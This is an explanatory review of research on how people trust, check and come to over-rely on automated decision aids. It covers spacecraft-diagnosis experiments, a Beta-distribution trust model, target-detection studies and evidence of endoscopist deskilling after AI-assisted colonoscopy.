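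| | Vehicles missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who learned the true odds | 81 | 12 |
| Novice who saw too many misses | 49 | 66 |
| Expert who learned the true odds | 24 | 14 |
| Expert who saw too many misses | 14 | 30 |

The novice and the expert both find more of the unmarked vehicles after the exaggerated training, but the novice's errors rise from about 93 to 115 and the expert's only from 39 to 44. The novice relies more on the learned odds, so is harmed more when they are wrong. The exaggeration could still be worthwhile if missing a vehicle is much worse than filing a false report. Otherwise, trainers could use extra failures to show what each kind of failure looks like, then give analysts a longer run of images with errors at the detector's real rates.

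## How do the timing of failures and long use change reliance?

Trust in an automated aid drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly as the aid gives correct outputs. In the clearest experiment on timing, people who saw an aid fail early kept checking it more thoroughly for two hours, even though their trust slowly recovered. But when checking takes time away from other work, people may check less as they gain experience, even if the aid is often wrong.

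### One failure at the start

The spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which an early wrong diagnosis made students less likely to accept a later one, also varied how long the 88 students used the aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment in more detail, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

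Half of the students received five correct diagnoses in about 30 minutes, and the other half received 20 over two hours. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. In each half, one group of 22 students also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start.

The researchers tracked how much the two groups that worked for two hours trusted the aid. Students whose aid had not failed trusted it more and more over the first 90 minutes. When it then gave a wrong diagnosis, their trust fell slightly below its starting level. Students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start lost trust sharply, and the loss was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Their trust then recovered slowly, without reaching the other group's level, and the failure at the end lowered it less than the one at the start had.

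Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for one early failure. This number is an estimate because students rated their trust only between blocks of work, and the last rating before the final failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses.

Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, so they skipped about a third as many. The gap lasted for the whole two hours, and checking did not fall significantly in either group. The effect of the early failure would have seemed to wear off in a survey of trust, even though these students continued to check more than the others.

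The errors at the end of the session followed neither trust nor checking closely.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Longer use did not lead to more errors, which surprised the researchers. The early failure seems to have protected students more after 30 minutes than after two hours, so the protection may fade. But two or three people behaving differently would have changed that result, and the students' checking showed no sign of declining.

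Two hours is also a short time. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work. Their students had trained for hours and been told to always cross-check, so they may have kept checking longer than busy staff would.

### A model of how trust changes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple mathematical account of these ups and downs. A person's trust lies between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve confined to that range. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve, and its average is the predicted trust:

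trust = α / (α + β)

Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before using the machine. Guo and Yang estimate the two starting values and the two fixed amounts separately for each person, and find that a failure usually adds more to β than a success adds to α.

Suppose a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 5 to β. This ratio is only an illustration, as Guo and Yang do not propose a fixed one. An analyst starts with α = 18 and β = 2, equivalent to 18 successes and two failures counted equally, so trust is 18/20, or 0.90. One failure raises β to 7, and trust falls to 18/25, or 0.72. Trust then needs 22 successes to reach 0.85 and 45 to return to 0.90.

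A long record makes trust hard to change. If the analyst had seen 200 more successes before that failure, trust would have risen to 218/220, or 0.99, and the failure would have lowered it only to 218/225, or 0.97.

Applying the same numbers to the two-hour spacecraft sessions gives these predictions:

| Predicted trust | Wrong diagnosis at the start | No earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 0.90 | 0.90 |
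| After the opening failure | 0.72 | – |
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| After the final failure | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The model correctly predicts that students with no earlier failure end below their starting level, and that the final failure reduces the others' trust less than the opening one did. But trust recovers too slowly in the model, where 20 correct diagnoses restore only about two thirds of what was lost. Twenty would be enough if a failure counted only slightly more than two successes, or if it counted the same as five but trust had started at 0.80. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody knows how a rating out of ten translates into the model's scale.

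The model also shows that analysts can react more strongly to a failure than to a success without overreacting, because a failure is more informative when the aid is usually right. Even if failures and successes had equal weight, one failure would lower the analyst's trust from 0.90 to 0.86, while one success would raise it by less than 0.01.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who watched for threats in images from simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received each person's first ten ratings and then one in every ten. Its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. It worked less well for people whose trust swung widely and for the four who reported almost no trust throughout.

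The model assumes that the machine's reliability never changes, but a detector's reliability can change after a software update or a move to unfamiliar terrain. If the detector started getting half its outputs wrong after those 200 successes, the experienced analyst would see about 18 failures before their trust fell to 0.72, the level the new analyst reached after one. The model also assumes that people learn at once whether each output was right, but analysts seldom learn that about an unmarked vehicle. Finally, the model has only one trust score, although the students in the training experiments became cautious only about the kind of failure they had seen.

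### Checking less with experience

In the spacecraft experiment, the aid failed once or twice. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang studied an aid that failed on 20 of 100 trials, and their 41 university students still followed it more over time.

The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for human figures in four photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. The aid announced "danger" or "safe", and 70 per cent of its alerts and 84 per cent of its all-clears were correct. Nobody told the students these accuracy rates, but they received feedback after every trial.

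Schuler and Yang counted how often students followed the aid without opening the photographs. This measure is stricter than ordinary compliance because it leaves out cases where students looked at the photographs and agreed with the aid.

| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed unchecked (%) | 29 | 42 | 53 | 54 |
| All-clears accepted unchecked (%) | 44 | 57 | 63 | 65 |
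| Detection score | 102 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Tracking score | 156 | 182 | 200 | 202 |

These averages describe few of the students. In the last 25 trials, 16 of the 41 followed more than 90 per cent of alerts without checking them, 15 followed fewer than 10 per cent unchecked, and ten were in between. For all-clears, 20 students accepted nearly all of them unchecked and six almost none. Most students had settled on either following the aid or checking it, so the average's move towards the aid's accuracy does not show that individual students' trust was well judged.

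The scoring gave little reason to check, so checking less was not clearly a mistake. Each trial offered up to ten points for tracking and five for detection. Checking the photographs after an alert could save the five points lost to a false alarm, but only 30 per cent of alerts were false, so it gained at most 1.5 points on average. After an all-clear, it gained at most 0.8 points on average. While checking, the student was neglecting the tracking task. Detection scores stayed level as checking fell, and total scores rose.

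The result is therefore weak evidence of complacency, but it does show that regular failures won't keep people checking if they lose more by checking than they gain. An analyst with a long queue of images faces a similar choice, except that missing a launcher may do far more harm than losing five points.

### Which failures lower trust most?

Some failures lower people's trust more than others, but Guo and Yang's model treats them all alike. In an experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image they had seen before, received an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong. It also seemed to lower trust more when the person had been right unaided, although that difference was marginal. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had been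 wrong unaided.

Experts have more reason than novices to lose trust in the same detector because they are more often right without it. More of its errors therefore contradict a correct answer, and fewer of its successes prevent a mistake.

An aid's errors on easy images reduce reliance more than its errors on difficult ones. In two target-detection experiments published in 2006, some people used an aid that made errors on easy images, while others used one that erred only on difficult images. Those who saw easy errors trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult images, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

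That reaction can lead people to reject the more useful detector. Suppose an analyst finds 48 of 50 easy vehicles and 25 of 50 hard ones. One detector misses 20 of the hard vehicles, and another misses 20 of the easy ones. If the analyst keeps their own finds and accepts every correct mark, the pair would miss about ten vehicles with the first detector but only about one with the second, because the analyst finds most of the easy vehicles without help. But the second detector's misses look foolish, and an analyst who stops believing its marks on hard images because of them loses most of its value.

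Whether a case is easy depends on the reader, so a novice may miss an error that looks absurd to an expert. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with 111 people who reviewed a simulated system's labels for 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. The experienced participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the novices were mostly computing students. The system labeled only 19 of the images correctly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

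The order in which participants saw wrong and correct labels affected only the experienced ones. Those who saw the wrong labels first had lower average trust than every other group, and their trust stayed low as the system improved. One of them noticed the improvement but no longer trusted the system. Those who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy.

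The difference in average trust is partly unavoidable, because anyone who sees the correct labels first has good reason to trust the system for the first half of the session. The final estimates of accuracy are better evidence that order matters. Experienced participants who had seen the same 40 labels gave significantly higher estimates if the correct ones had come first. Guo and Yang's model can't produce this result, because it only adds up successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect final trust.

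Nobody told the participants which labels were wrong, so the novices' trust probably stayed steady because they did not notice the errors. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices who could recognise errors might react as the experienced participants did. The spacecraft students were also new to their aid, and a failure they could recognise sharply lowered their trust. The entomology study measured ratings rather than decisions, and its system was wrong more often than right, so distrust was reasonable.

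Early luck could still lead analysts who use the same detector to rely on it differently. If nine in ten of its marks are right, about 35 per cent of analysts will see no wrong mark among their first ten, and about 26 per cent will see at least two. Skilled analysts in the second group may take longest to rely on the detector again. The opposite problem, too much reliance, arose in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, which opened with ten correct suggestions.

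### Do experts lose skill when they work with an aid?

Long use of an aid may also change how well people perform without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

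After the AI was introduced, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers could therefore compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with unaided ones from the three months after it. They measured how often endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found (%) |
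|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 795 | 28.4 |
| Unaided, after AI | 648 | 22.4 |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3 |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes endoscopists less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

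However, this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. The heavier workload could have led to quicker examinations, but the researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, because the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of them.

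The results with AI also suggest that patients or working conditions changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If nothing else had changed, endoscopists using AI should have found adenomas in roughly 36 per cent of patients, but they found them in 25.3 per cent. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists had become worse at finding them even with AI, or this AI helped much less than those in the trials.

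The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The five women account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections, so the average depends heavily on a few people. The centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest, and the researchers acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain this.

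Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A drop in effort is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Effort might recover quickly if the AI were removed for good, whereas regaining lost skill would require retraining.

Whichever explanation is right, the measured benefit of AI in this study depends on the baseline. AI seems to have raised detection by 2.9 points when only colonoscopies done after its introduction are compared. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than detection before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant. An agency that tests analysts with and without a detector after months of use could similarly overestimate the detector's benefit, because their unaided scores may have fallen in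 the meantime.

Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment published with the study that called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The journal later published replies, including letters from Levartovsky and Kopylov and from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told The Hospitalist that the result did not mean doctors should avoid AI.

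Another experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that the skills people lose depend on which tasks the aid does for them. Students ran the simulated spacecraft by hand, then with an aid, then by hand again. Those whose aid had carried out repairs did not improve at stabilising the system manually, while students who had kept doing that work did. But the students whose aid had carried out repairs improved at diagnosing faults as much as students who had never had an aid, probably because they had kept checking its diagnoses. An analyst who spends the day judging boxes still practises telling trucks from rocks but gets less practice at searching unmarked ground, so if the same pattern holds, searching skill would decline first.
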